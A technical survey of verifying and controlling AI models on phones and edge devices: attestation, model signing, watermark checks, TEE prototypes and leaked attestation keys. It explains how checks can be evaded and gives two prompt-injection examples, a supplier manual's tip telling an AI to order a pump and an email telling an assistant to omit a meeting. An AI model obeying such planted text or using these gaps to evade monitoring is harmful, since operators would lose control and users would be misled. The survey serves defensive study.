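Passing a check shows only what state a device was in earlier, which on phones is often the state at start-up. The Android certificate in the licence exchange records the phone's state when the hardware made the key. If malicious software takes over the phone a day later, the certificate is still valid. Requesting a new certificate may not help, because it will correctly show that the phone started with genuine software. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device can always change right after it produces evidence. A verifier can only decide how old a result it will tolerate.

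Android keeps checking some files after start-up. A component called dm-verity protects the system partitions while the phone runs, according to the Austrian software company A-SIT Plus. This covers the operating system's own files, but not programs already in memory or a model that an app has downloaded.

An attacker who controls a phone's operating system cannot copy a key kept in protected hardware, but can still use it on that phone. Blessing and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such storage. A valid signature therefore shows that the phone took part in a request, but not that the genuine app wrote it.

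The phone that passes attestation may not be the phone that is running the model. One compromised but genuine device can pass on behalf of many altered copies of an app elsewhere. Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys that a device has attested over 30 days, since an unusually high number suggests that the device is being used this way, though Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* says that certainty is impossible. Newer Android certificate chains contain a similar count of the certificates that a device has recently received.

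The standard fields of all three services describe devices, keys and apps, and none identifies an AI model. If an app downloads its weights after installation, the operator needs to check those files separately. Even if these checks pass, the right weights can still produce bad answers, such as the misreading of the hospital letter.

### How many apps use it

Few Android apps use attestation at all. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 apps, collected in April 2025, for traces of Play Integrity or of SafetyNet, the older Google service that it replaced. About 90% contained neither. The rest look worse on closer inspection, because Google had shut SafetyNet down that January. Their counts give these shares, in which the last column includes apps that still contained SafetyNet as well:

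| Category | Apps | Neither service | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

So only one banking app in forty referred to a Google attestation service that still worked. The government apps, most of them American, show how slowly developers replace a service that has stopped working. Across the versions the researchers could trace, nine apps moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, seven removed SafetyNet without a replacement, and 90 still contained it with no sign of the new service. More than half of the government apps had gone without an update for over two and a half years.

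Some apps that include Play Integrity may do so by accident. In about a third of the apps where the researchers found its code, the code was only inside third-party components, such as Google's sign-in library. In many of these cases, the check protects the component maker's servers and does little for the app itself.

*KeyDroid* covers Android Key Attestation, which the *AttestLens* count leaves out. Blessing and colleagues examined 490,119 free apps with at least 10,000 downloads each and found 2,724 requests for attestation, or 0.98% of the keys the apps created in protected storage. Even if every request came from a different app, only about 0.6% of the apps in the study would have requested attestation.

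The paper describes this as a significant increase over a January 2021 scan, which found five apps using key attestation among 112,886. An increase is plausible, but the older scan counted apps and the newer one counted keys, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Both studies used static analysis, searching the apps' code without running it. This method can count code that never runs, such as a leftover library, and miss code that a developer has disguised. Its main limitation is that it cannot show what happens on the developer's server, which makes the decision. It would count an app as using attestation even if the app requested a verdict that nobody read.

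*AttestLens* also did not count the services that Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi offer for their own devices. Neither study covered iPhones or industrial equipment, and neither looked separately at apps that run an AI model.

Low adoption is sometimes reasonable. MacDonald and Herwig point out that an app without a server has little need for attestation, because there is nobody to receive the evidence and nothing to withhold. A note-taking app with a fully local model may be one example. Banking apps do rely on servers, yet the researchers found no sign that those without Play Integrity made up for it with other protections. Of these apps, 51.6% checked for root access (full control of the phone), compared with 86.0% of those with Play Integrity.

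### When the check shuts out another operating system

Some people replace their phone's Android version with one they consider safer or more private, such as GrapheneOS, which runs on Google's Pixel phones. Its developers object to how apps use Play Integrity. They keep a list of apps "banning GrapheneOS" and write that "these apps are enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". They argue that the apps exclude GrapheneOS only because it does not license Google's package of mobile apps and services, and they call it much more secure than the systems these apps allow.

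Google replies that Play Integrity supplies signals and does not block anyone. Each developer chooses what to do with the signals. Any developer can also use Android Key Attestation directly.

That is true, but the device label requires an image from a certified manufacturer, so a developer who insists on that label excludes GrapheneOS, even if unintentionally. The label also doesn't require recent updates, so a phone with its original software and no security patch for two years can receive it, while a fully patched GrapheneOS phone cannot. The objection is sound on this point. However, the evidence here that GrapheneOS is more secure is its own developers' word. Certification also has some value, since it means that the manufacturer's software has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests.

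Direct verification would let a service accept both. GrapheneOS publishes the boot key hashes for 21 Pixel models in a signed file. When a phone's boot state is "self-signed", the service can check the phone's key hash against that file and admit the phone if it matches. The service can also set its own minimum patch level instead of accepting Google's. Because it reads the evidence itself, it doesn't need Google's servers for each verdict, though it still needs Google's root certificates and revocation list.

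The drawback is that the service has to do the work that Play Integrity would have done. It must keep up with changes of root certificate, add new boot keys as phones come out, and decide which alternative operating systems to trust. A small developer may not be equipped to make that last decision. An operator that sends a model to phones should make that choice deliberately, because someone whose phone fails the check may have tampered with it or may just have installed an operating system that the operator never considered.

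## Checking that the approved model is the one loaded

A phone can pass attestation while running a model its operator never approved, because the standard evidence describes only the device, its keys and its apps. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, therefore separates trust in the runtime, meaning the hardware and software that execute the model, from trust in the model artefacts. Operators use attestation to check the runtime. To check the artefacts, they use provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it was built.

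Neither check is enough on its own. A factory gateway that starts with genuine, fully patched software will pass attestation even if it then loads a weights file that an intruder has swapped. If malware controls a laptop's operating system, genuine and correctly signed weights still pass the provenance check, but the malware can copy them from memory or change the model's answers before the user sees them. Microsoft wants a verifier to require both kinds of evidence before it releases weights, keys or data to a device.

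The machine that built the model could also have been compromised, and a signature on the finished file would not reveal this. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another runtime that must supply evidence, and traces the chain of evidence back to hardware the verifier accepts.

### The ordinary checks, in order

The operator first needs a list of what it approved. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and in May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI version. These elements include the model's name, version, producer, hash and lineage (such as the earlier model it came from), and hashes of the datasets. If someone finds a flaw in a base model, the lineage entries help the operator find which of its devices run models derived from it.

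The elements are voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that such a list "by itself is not sufficient". An author without access to the model file may enter its hash as unknown, so the operator has no hash to check the loaded model against. The list also has no separate element for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so an operator can fill in every element without recording them.

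Next, the device should verify a signature before it loads the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signer hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.

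According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign a model's weights or packaged program but not its templates, which wrap a user's message in extra text before the model reads it. The paper's attack succeeded through the unsigned templates. Signing the whole bundle, including the templates, and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

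Checking also lags behind signing. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from July, Mihai Maruseac explained that NVIDIA signs the models on its hub and that Kaggle, another hub, signs models on upload and verifies them. Maruseac could only hope that PyTorch and similar frameworks, the software that loads models, would one day refuse a model with a bad signature. Enforcement is still manual on servers too, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). For now an operator has to build the check into its own software. It should run at loading, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends, because a check at download misses a file that someone swaps afterwards. (Rejecting an old but validly signed model also takes a version counter.)

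The device can then report the hash of its model to the operator. The Canadian Centre suggests including model hashes and attestation results in telemetry and raising an alert when a hash changes. If ordinary software sends the report, malware can send the expected hash instead. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a stronger method for servers, in which attestation covers the program that runs the model. That program hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in the signed evidence. The hash can be trusted because the verifier has already checked the program that computed it.

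Finally, the operator can encrypt the model so that only one device can decrypt it, which makes a stolen copy useless on any other device. The intended device must still decrypt the weights to run the model, though, and malware with enough control of that device can read them then.

### A hash identifies a file

A matching hash doesn't show how the approved model behaves. Inspecting the weights doesn't help either, because people find out that a model is malicious only when they run it, as Maruseac said on the OpenSSF podcast.

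A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model behaves differently, because a hash check would reject harmless variants as well as sabotaged ones. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, compressed one model twice, changing only a compiler setting, and got two different files. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, the files scored 10.744 and 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In another test on the same model, small edits to the weights made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

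Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, but phones and laptops run compressed copies. Compression produces a new file with a new hash, so the signature on the original doesn't cover it. Signing the compressed file shows who signed it, but not that it is a faithful copy of the original. Someone else could confirm that by repeating the compression and comparing the results, if they knew exactly how the publisher had done it.

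Liu and Tsai looked for that information in 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and found that none recorded enough of it. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were available, and only a record of the compression software and settings was missing.

Those settings matter because some computers round once after multiplying and adding, while others round after each step. The tiny differences change which values the compression program stores. With default settings, three of the four compression types that Liu and Tsai tried produced different files on Arm and x86 computers. They also tried to reproduce eight published files, and matched one using only what the publisher's description disclosed. After they supplied two missing settings, they matched seven on x86 and five on Arm.

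Accepting any file close to the expected one would be convenient but could let edits through. When Liu and Tsai allowed for the rounding differences they had seen, about two million small edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could go undetected. None of their statistical tests detected the edits behind the wrong answer about "hot" either.

An operator that compresses its own models can avoid most of this by keeping the hash of every file it produces as a reference value. An operator that downloads a copy compressed by someone else must either trust that person or redo the compression. OpenSSF is working on a signature format that could include a signed claim that one model is a compressed version of another.

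Adapters also need reference values, because adding one leaves the base model's file and hash unchanged. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a base model for a task, such as summarising repair reports. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) found that an adapter could pass an audit at full precision and still produce compromised decisions once the model was compressed, so an operator should test the exact combination of adapter and compressed model it ships.

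### AttestLLM: a watermark that the device keeps checking

A check at load time can't detect a change made while the model runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps checking, so that a device vendor can block any language model it has not authorised. The system is designed to stop a reseller from replacing the built-in model, and its stated aim is to protect the vendor's intellectual property.

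The vendor first hides a watermark, a pattern of bits specific to the device, in the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The vendor chooses secret inputs and adjusts each layer slightly until its outputs, once a secret matrix has transformed them, spell out that layer's share of the bits. For a layer M with incoming numbers a and target bits B, the procedure looks for an adjusted layer M′ and a matrix W that minimise

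|W(M′(a)) − B| + α‖M′ − M‖²

The first term measures the error in the watermark's bits. The second penalises changes to the weights, so that the model stays about as good as before, and α sets the size of the penalty. The watermark averages 20 bits per layer, with fewer in the more sensitive layers. Compression distorts the watermark, so the vendor adjusts the layers once before compressing and again afterwards.

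On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory and the checker runs in a trusted execution environment. After every 100 tokens, the checker picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, feeds them the secret inputs and reads the bits. One wrong bit stops the model and resets the device. Meanwhile, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, watches the memory that holds the model. This monitoring is meant to stop an attacker from presenting the genuine model for checking while running another.

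Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, on an eight-core Arm board with 16 GB of memory. Every watermarked model passed. In the unmarked versions, between 56% and 81% of the watermark bits happened to match, but no layer matched on every bit, so the system would have blocked them all. The checks added 9.3% to the time per token for models compressed to 4 bits per weight and 8.3% for those compressed to 8 bits, and increased energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the protected environment added 473% and 626% to the time, respectively.

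They tested tampering on one model, an 8-bit Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. When they retrained four of its 32 layers, those four failed, and when they retrained all 32, all 32 failed. Each check samples only a few layers, however, so it can miss the altered ones. If an attacker has altered t of N layers and each check samples k, the chance that r checks in a row all miss is

[C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]^r

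where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the paper's example, with 4 of 36 layers altered and 4 sampled, one check misses 61% of the time and ten checks all miss 0.7% of the time. Ten checks correspond to a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Shorter answers and smaller changes are harder to catch. By the same formula, a single altered layer would escape all ten checks 31% of the time, unless the hypervisor caught the change first.

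Passing the watermark check is also weaker evidence than a matching hash, because someone could alter a layer's weights without changing the bits it produces on the secret inputs. Testing the watermark by retraining the model on one dataset does not establish the smallest edit it would detect.

The system is designed for an attacker who knows the method but not the secret inputs or keys, and who cannot alter the trusted execution environment. It also depends on the operating system being uncompromised. Those assumptions may suit a reseller, but they exclude an owner who has taken over the operating system, which is what worries a carmaker whose customers want to remove a driving limit.

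For oversight, the larger problem is that a vendor can watermark a harmful model as easily as a safe one, and the check will treat both as authorised. It will also stop an owner from replacing the harmful model with a better one that lacks the watermark. The paper describes a device that blocks models locally without sending signed evidence to a remote operator or regulator, so neither would learn from AttestLLM which model a phone is running.

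### PAL\*M: evidence about how someone made or used a model

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest that a particular operation on particular inputs produced a particular output, a relationship called a property. For compression, the evidence includes hashes of the original model, the settings and the compressed result. A verifier can use this evidence to confirm that a compressed file came from the approved original without repeating the compression. This provides the link that Liu and Tsai found missing.

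The system covers other operations in the same way. For fine-tuning, it hashes any adapter separately from the base model. For an evaluation, it hashes the test questions and the score. For a chat session, the evidence ties each answer to the model, the prompt and the earlier conversation.

The work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a whole operating system that the processor isolates from the host computer. The requester names an operation and sends a one-time challenge. The virtual machine hashes the inputs as they enter its protected memory, runs the operation with help from a graphics processor that has its own protected mode, and hashes the outputs. The hardware then signs these hashes together with the challenge and a measurement of the virtual machine's software.

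Large training datasets complicate this, because they stay on a disk that the host could alter, and training reads the records in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of reading, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the records can be read in random order without changing H. Swapping two records does change H, because each record is hashed together with its position.

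Chantasantitam and colleagues tested training with GPT-2 and used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini for most of their other tests. The table below gives their times for Llama, with datasets held in memory during fine-tuning and evaluation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Operation | Without the evidence | With it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
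| Compression | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 5% |
| Evaluation on a general-knowledge test | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 13% |
| Single prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |

The paper's abstract reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the paper's figure for the chat session is 11.4%. The paper also calculates overhead as a share of the longer time, which makes it look smaller. The single prompt took about three times as long, but its overhead by this measure is 66%. Most of the extra time is spent hashing the 15 GB model, so the overhead matters little over a long job but a great deal for one quick question.

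PAL\*M assumes a stronger adversary than AttestLLM, one who controls the host computer, its disk and the network. It assumes that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's graphics processor can be trusted, and it excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. The paper reports no detection rate to compare with AttestLLM's. It supports its security claims with a formal analysis, in which a program called Tamarin Prover confirmed that this adversary cannot forge or replay evidence in a mathematical model of the protocol.

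All the measurements come from an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. An edge operator could use the method today to document how it made a model before shipping it, but the tests don't show that a phone or a factory gateway could produce the same evidence about what it runs.

*Attestable Audit* also proposes linking the hash of a vendor's secret weights to a test result, such as a score for resisting prompt injection. A hospital buying a model would learn more from the result than from the hash alone, but only about what the test covers.

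### Changes that leave the weights alone

An assistant can behave differently even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a factory's maintenance assistant has a system prompt that tells it to ask a supervisor before ordering parts. Deleting that instruction changes what the assistant does, and so does editing the description of its ordering tool, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. If the assistant also uses retrieval, in which software searches a store of manuals and adds relevant passages to the prompt, replacing a manual can change its advice.

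These files need the same protection as the weights, and the Canadian Centre recommends write protection, change logs and signatures for them. OpenSSF plans to extend its signatures to the instruction files that agents use. That should take little new code, because its library already treats a model as a folder of files.

Reference values work well for a system prompt that changes with each release, but less well for a store of manuals that changes every day. Microsoft recommends delivering approved updates through a trusted build system, so that a change made on site shows up as a deviation. An assistant that reads incoming email is even harder to check, because nobody can approve every message in advance.

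Signing the documents does not solve this either. Suppose the factory's pump supplier signs a manual that includes a page of customer tips. One tip is an instruction for any AI assistant reading the page to order a replacement pump immediately. The signature is valid because the supplier published those words, but the model receives the manual and its own instructions as one stretch of text, and it may follow the tip. Microsoft points out that a signature can prove where data came from but not that the content is safe for an AI system to interpret.

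Microsoft advises operators to assume that some such instructions will get through and to limit what the model can do in response. A separate program with fixed rules decides which of the model's actions to allow, how often and with which credentials. In the factory, that program could block any order above a set price until a supervisor approves it, but it would still let through an unnecessary order below that price.

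## Running the model inside protected hardware

A separate program can block the factory assistant's expensive orders only if nobody can alter that program. The model's weights and the code that checks them need the same protection, so an operator might want to put all three in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated from the operating system. However, a phone's TEE is poorly suited to running a language model.

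### Two worlds on one chip

Most phones have Arm processors, and Arm calls its TEE TrustZone. It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system and a few trusted applications. Software switches between worlds by calling a security monitor, the most privileged code on the chip. A memory controller marks some regions of memory as secure and blocks the normal world from reading them. Devices attached to the processor also belong to one world or the other.

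The protection works in only one direction. *ASTER* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) points out that the secure world can read all of the normal world's memory, so a bug in one trusted application can expose Android itself. The phone's manufacturer controls what runs in the secure world, so an app developer needs the manufacturer's cooperation to put a model there.

### Why a language model fits badly

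TrustZone can typically protect only eight memory regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch. Manufacturers usually have the phone set aside a small, fixed amount of memory when it starts, which is enough for managing keys but far too little for a language model. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters takes up 7.5 GB at 8 bits per weight.

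Permanently reserving that much memory would take up about half of the total on a 16 GB phone. When Wu and colleagues held 8 GB in the secure world on a test board, a database in the normal world slowed from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Reserving the memory only when someone asks a question is also slow, because the operating system has to move other data to clear an unbroken stretch. Reserving 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

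The other obstacle is the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for the arithmetic that models do. Manufacturers assign it to the normal world, where camera and photo apps use it, and its driver cannot easily switch between the two worlds. A model in the secure world therefore has to run on the general-purpose processor (CPU). Excluding the time to load the model, processing a 128-token prompt before the first word of the answer took 30.06 seconds on the CPU in the secure world and 1.94 seconds with the NPU in the normal world.

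Longer prompts make this worse. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of the same size, running on the CPU, took 164 seconds to produce the first word of its response to a 512-token prompt, which could be a question about a hospital letter.

### Two ways to make room

TZ-LLM and FlexServe are prototypes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University designed to remove both obstacles. Their papers have two authors in common.

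TZ-LLM keeps a language model's weights encrypted in ordinary storage. The model runs its layers in a fixed order, so while the processor works on one layer, TZ-LLM can reserve memory for the next ones, read their weights and decrypt them. Each new piece of memory adjoins the last, which keeps the protected region continuous. After the answer, TZ-LLM releases memory starting from the far end of the region. If there is room, it keeps the first layers loaded so that the next answer can start sooner.

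Wang and colleagues split the NPU's driver so that the normal and secure worlds can share the NPU. The full driver, over 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal world and schedules jobs. For each protected job, a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, waits for any earlier job to finish, and then takes over. It also checks that each job arrives once and in the right order, since a compromised operating system might replay or reorder them.

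FlexServe adds a small hypervisor beneath the operating system. The hypervisor can hide individual pages of memory, so the protected memory doesn't have to be one unbroken stretch. Claiming 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds. The operating system still controls how much memory the model gets and can request some of it back, but the secure world selects which pages to return and wipes them first. When a protected job needs the NPU, the hypervisor isolates the NPU and its existing driver.

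Wang and colleagues considered hiding pages but decided against it because the extra layer slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown, 2.46%, on different tests, and they switch the layer off when nobody is using the model. This removes the slowdown, but Wang and colleagues note that it also removes the protection, so the system has to clear the protected memory first. The weights would then have to load again before the model could answer the next question.

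| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep the weights from the device's user | Keep the weights and the user's data from a compromised operating system |
| Test hardware | Orange Pi 5 Plus board, 16 GB | NanoPC-T6 board, 16 GB |
| Models, all at 8 bits per weight | TinyLlama, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Llama 3, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
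| Wait for the first token, compared with a simple secure-world version | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 10.05 times faster on average |
| Speed of later tokens, compared with an unprotected model | 1.3% to 4.9% slower | 3.0% slower on average |
| Effect on other software | Up to 6.7% slower while the model prepares its first token | 2.8% slower |

The simple secure-world version in both studies used only the CPU and allocated all its memory at the start, so it was easy to outperform. A comparison with an unprotected model is more useful to an operator deciding whether to use protected hardware. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first token than an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage. With prompts of exactly 128 tokens, it took up to 55.3% longer. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead was as high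 as 8.5 times, although keeping some layers loaded reduces it.

Wu and colleagues also compared FlexServe with a stronger protected version that used the NPU and loaded layers while it calculated. This version is similar to TZ-LLM but not identical. FlexServe produced its first token 2.44 times faster on average, but the advantage depended on how full the memory was. With no background load, the two systems were about equally fast from a cold start.

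These results are encouraging, but they come from development boards rather than phones, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. TZ-LLM fetches every part of a model in advance, which would undo much of the benefit of models, such as Apple's larger one, that load only the parts a prompt needs. Wu and colleagues say FlexServe's design could accommodate these models, but their prototype supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 series.

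### What each prototype still trusts

TZ-LLM trusts the processor and NPU hardware, the security monitor, the trusted operating system, the small NPU driver and the program that runs the model. It does not trust the main operating system or other applications running under the trusted operating system. FlexServe trusts the secure-world software and its own hypervisor. It also assumes that the main operating system is genuine when the device starts, but that an attacker may take it over later.

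Trusting the secure world is a substantial assumption. Researchers have found many bugs in trusted applications. Kuhne and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes load an old, vulnerable version of a trusted application after the manufacturer has fixed the bug.

Both prototypes also exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat models. Excluding physical attacks is awkward for TZ-LLM because its adversary is the device's user, who has the device in hand, and TrustZone does not require memory to be encrypted. TZ-LLM can therefore stop a user who has taken over the operating system, but it does not claim to stop one with laboratory equipment. The defence may still be worthwhile, since most people trying to steal a model would try software attacks first.

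FlexServe's protection of the user's data also has a gap. If an ordinary Android app sends the hospital letter to a model in the secure world, malware that controls Android can read the letter before the app sends it and the explanation after it comes back. FlexServe still keeps the weights secret, but it protects the letter only if the program that sends it also runs in the secure world.

### A protected virtual machine instead

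Android can also isolate a model in a protected virtual machine, which runs beside Android in the normal world instead of in the secure world. The virtual machine has its own small operating system, and a hypervisor called pKVM keeps it separate from Android. According to Google's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, pKVM keeps the virtual machine's data confidential and its code intact even if Android or another protected virtual machine is compromised.

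Google preferred this arrangement because it can write and test one hypervisor itself, whereas each manufacturer supplies its own secure-world software, and because a bug in a protected virtual machine does not give an attacker access to the rest of the phone. pKVM is certified at Level 5 of SESIP, a scheme for evaluating the security of connected devices. Google says it will require manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security operations.

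TrustZone's secure world can still read the normal world's memory, including a protected virtual machine's, so bugs in a manufacturer's trusted applications also threaten this design. A second operating system takes up memory, and a hypervisor causes a slowdown even when the model is idle. Wu and colleagues give both as reasons to prefer their own system, FlexServe, but they did not measure it against a protected virtual machine.

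On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a version of this design for AI assistants. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a shared enclave that holds databases of the user's personal information, AI models, and agents that combine the two. An agent could look up the user's appointments, have a model summarise them and return only the summary to Android.

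The three parts are at different stages. Ang and Jiang say AISeal now uses Google's AppSearch for the database, as a reference implementation that manufacturers may replace with their own. They leave running models inside the vault to "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Gemini Nano. The controls on what leaves the vault are "designed to" let only the final answer out, which is a goal rather than a test result.

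The announcement therefore does not show that Gemini Nano already runs in a protected virtual machine. A reference implementation also does not mean that a particular phone has the feature. An operator would need to ask the manufacturer whether the phone includes AISeal, which databases AISeal protects and where the AI model runs.

### Arm's newer design

Arm has designed a successor to this arrangement, the Confidential Compute Architecture, or CCA. It keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds a realm world, which holds protected virtual machines, and a root world, which holds the firmware that enforces the boundaries. The processor checks the owner of each small block of memory, usually 4 KB, so protected memory no longer has to sit in a few long stretches.

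Neither Android nor the manufacturer's trusted applications could access a model in a realm, because the realm and secure worlds cannot read each other. The hardware would also measure the realm's contents as they load, so a remote verifier could request evidence about them before sending the realm any weights. But the realm world can read the normal world's memory. Kuhne and colleagues proposed changes to remove that privilege, which they tested on a simulator because they had no hardware with CCA.

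That shortage lasted until at least November 2025, when Wang and colleagues wrote in their paper that hardware for confidential virtual machines was "not currently available on mobile devices". Islet, a software project for CCA, has published a design for running Android services in realms, with remote attestation and encrypted storage tied to the device, but the design does not supply the missing hardware. An operator should not assume that a consumer device supports CCA until the manufacturer confirms that the specific product has the hardware and that its firmware enables it.

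### Protected for whom

Isolation can protect the publisher's weights, the user's data or the operator's monitoring code. These goals involve different adversaries and can conflict, although vendors tend to describe them all as security.

TZ-LLM protects the publisher by keeping the model's weights from anyone who uses the device, including an independent researcher who buys one to study the model. The researcher can still ask the model questions, but cannot examine the weights for signs of tampering or compare them with a published version. The encryption protects the publisher's investment, but it also makes it harder to find anything the publisher has got wrong or hidden.

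AISeal protects the user's data from malware in Android by processing it inside a vault, but the vault also hides that processing from any monitor running in Android. Suppose someone sends the user an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to leave Thursday's meeting out of its summary of the week. The assistant reads the email inside the vault and follows the instruction. The monitor would have access to the summary, which would look normal, but it could not detect which emails the assistant had read or what the model did with them.

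The operator could also try to put the monitor inside the protected hardware, to shield it from malware and from an owner who wants to remove it. But the monitor's reports would have to leave that hardware, and a report detailed enough to explain the missing meeting would probably reveal something about the user's email. Whoever controls the hardware would also have to allow the monitor inside. AICore already presents a version of this problem. Google isolates it from most other software on the phone and can change the short list of exceptions only through a full Android update. A company whose app uses Gemini Nano can record the requests its app makes, but it cannot add a monitor to AICore.

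In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that TEEs do not reconcile AI features with private messaging. An operator that moves its assistant into a TEE may therefore lose the ability to see what the assistant does and still face privacy objections.

FlexServe eases the conflict a little by producing a signed proof after each answer. The proof contains a hash of the request and a hash of the response, and a remote party can check the signature. If a patient complains that the assistant misread a drug dose and sends in the question, the answer and the proof, the operator could confirm that the protected model gave that answer without having collected anyone else's conversations. But the operator would learn nothing about exchanges that nobody reports,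 and if malware had changed the question on its way to the secure world, the proof would cover the changed question.

### What isolation leaves uncontrolled

A TEE cannot establish that its inputs are true. If malware altered an X-ray image on its way to a protected model, the evidence about the model's software would still look normal.

Protected hardware also cannot guarantee that the program inside it runs at all. TZ-LLM depends on the main operating system to schedule its work and read its files, and neither prototype tries to defend against attacks that only stop the service. A driver who wanted to remove a carmaker's limit might be unable to alter a monitor in the secure world but could still keep it from running. The carmaker would then have to detect the problem from the missing reports.

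The most important limit of isolation is that it protects the model from other software but doesn't restrict the model's own permissions. On phones, these permissions can be broad. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) describes agents that run as privileged parts of the operating system and carry out long tasks across several apps. If a user lets such an agent read files and send email, it may misunderstand a request and send a hospital letter to the wrong person. The TEE would not prevent this, because nobody has tampered with the weights or the protected memory, and the agent has permission for each step.

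## How hardware-backed evidence has failed

Protected hardware is designed to keep secrets and to produce evidence that a remote verifier can trust, and it has sometimes failed at both. It isn't designed to limit a model's permissions, so an agent sending an email to the wrong person is not a failure of the hardware.

The evidence depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can sign a false description of a device, and this has happened with both Android phones and server processors.

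### One key for a hundred thousand phones

For years, Google supplied the attestation keys for Android phones, and manufacturers installed the same key on a whole batch of phones at the factory. Google wanted phones to share keys because a key unique to one phone would let apps track its owner, as a serial number would. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) puts the minimum batch size at 100,000 devices.

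A valid signature therefore shows that the evidence came from some phone in the batch, but not which one. An operator might, for example, send its model only to phones with a locked bootloader. A phone with an unlocked bootloader would normally fail the check, because its protected hardware reports the true state. But with a copy of a leaked key, its owner could present a certificate describing a locked, fully patched phone. The signature would be genuine and the certificate chain would lead to Google's root, so the check would pass.

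A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* blames manufacturers for failing to protect these keys. Nobody had to break the cryptography to get them. A keybox is the package that holds a factory key and its certificates. Google forbids manufacturers to leave the keys unencrypted on phones they sell, but it cannot fully automate checks for this, so it relies partly on audits and on the manufacturers' own assurances. Many older phones store their keys safely, and A-SIT Plus considers it too pessimistic to assume that every factory key can leak.

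### Revocation and the gap before it

When a key leaks, Google can revoke its certificate. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, introduced a single public list for this purpose. The list includes only keys with a problem and marks each as revoked (permanent) or suspended (temporary). It can also give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw.

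The list protects against a leaked key only after several delays. Google first has to discover the leak, by analysing attestation data, finding keys on public websites or hearing from researchers. It then typically takes several days to revoke the key. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys often last between a few days and a couple of weeks. Leaked keys that are kept private and used sparingly attract less attention, so they probably last longer, perhaps much longer.

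Google may then delay revoking the key. It considers how many phones would be affected, and it usually waits if it can securely give them new keys. The delay is understandable, because revoking a shared key makes every phone in the batch fail attestation, including the unaltered ones. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* pointed out that owners could lose access to services such as Google Pay and could not fix the phone without the manufacturer.

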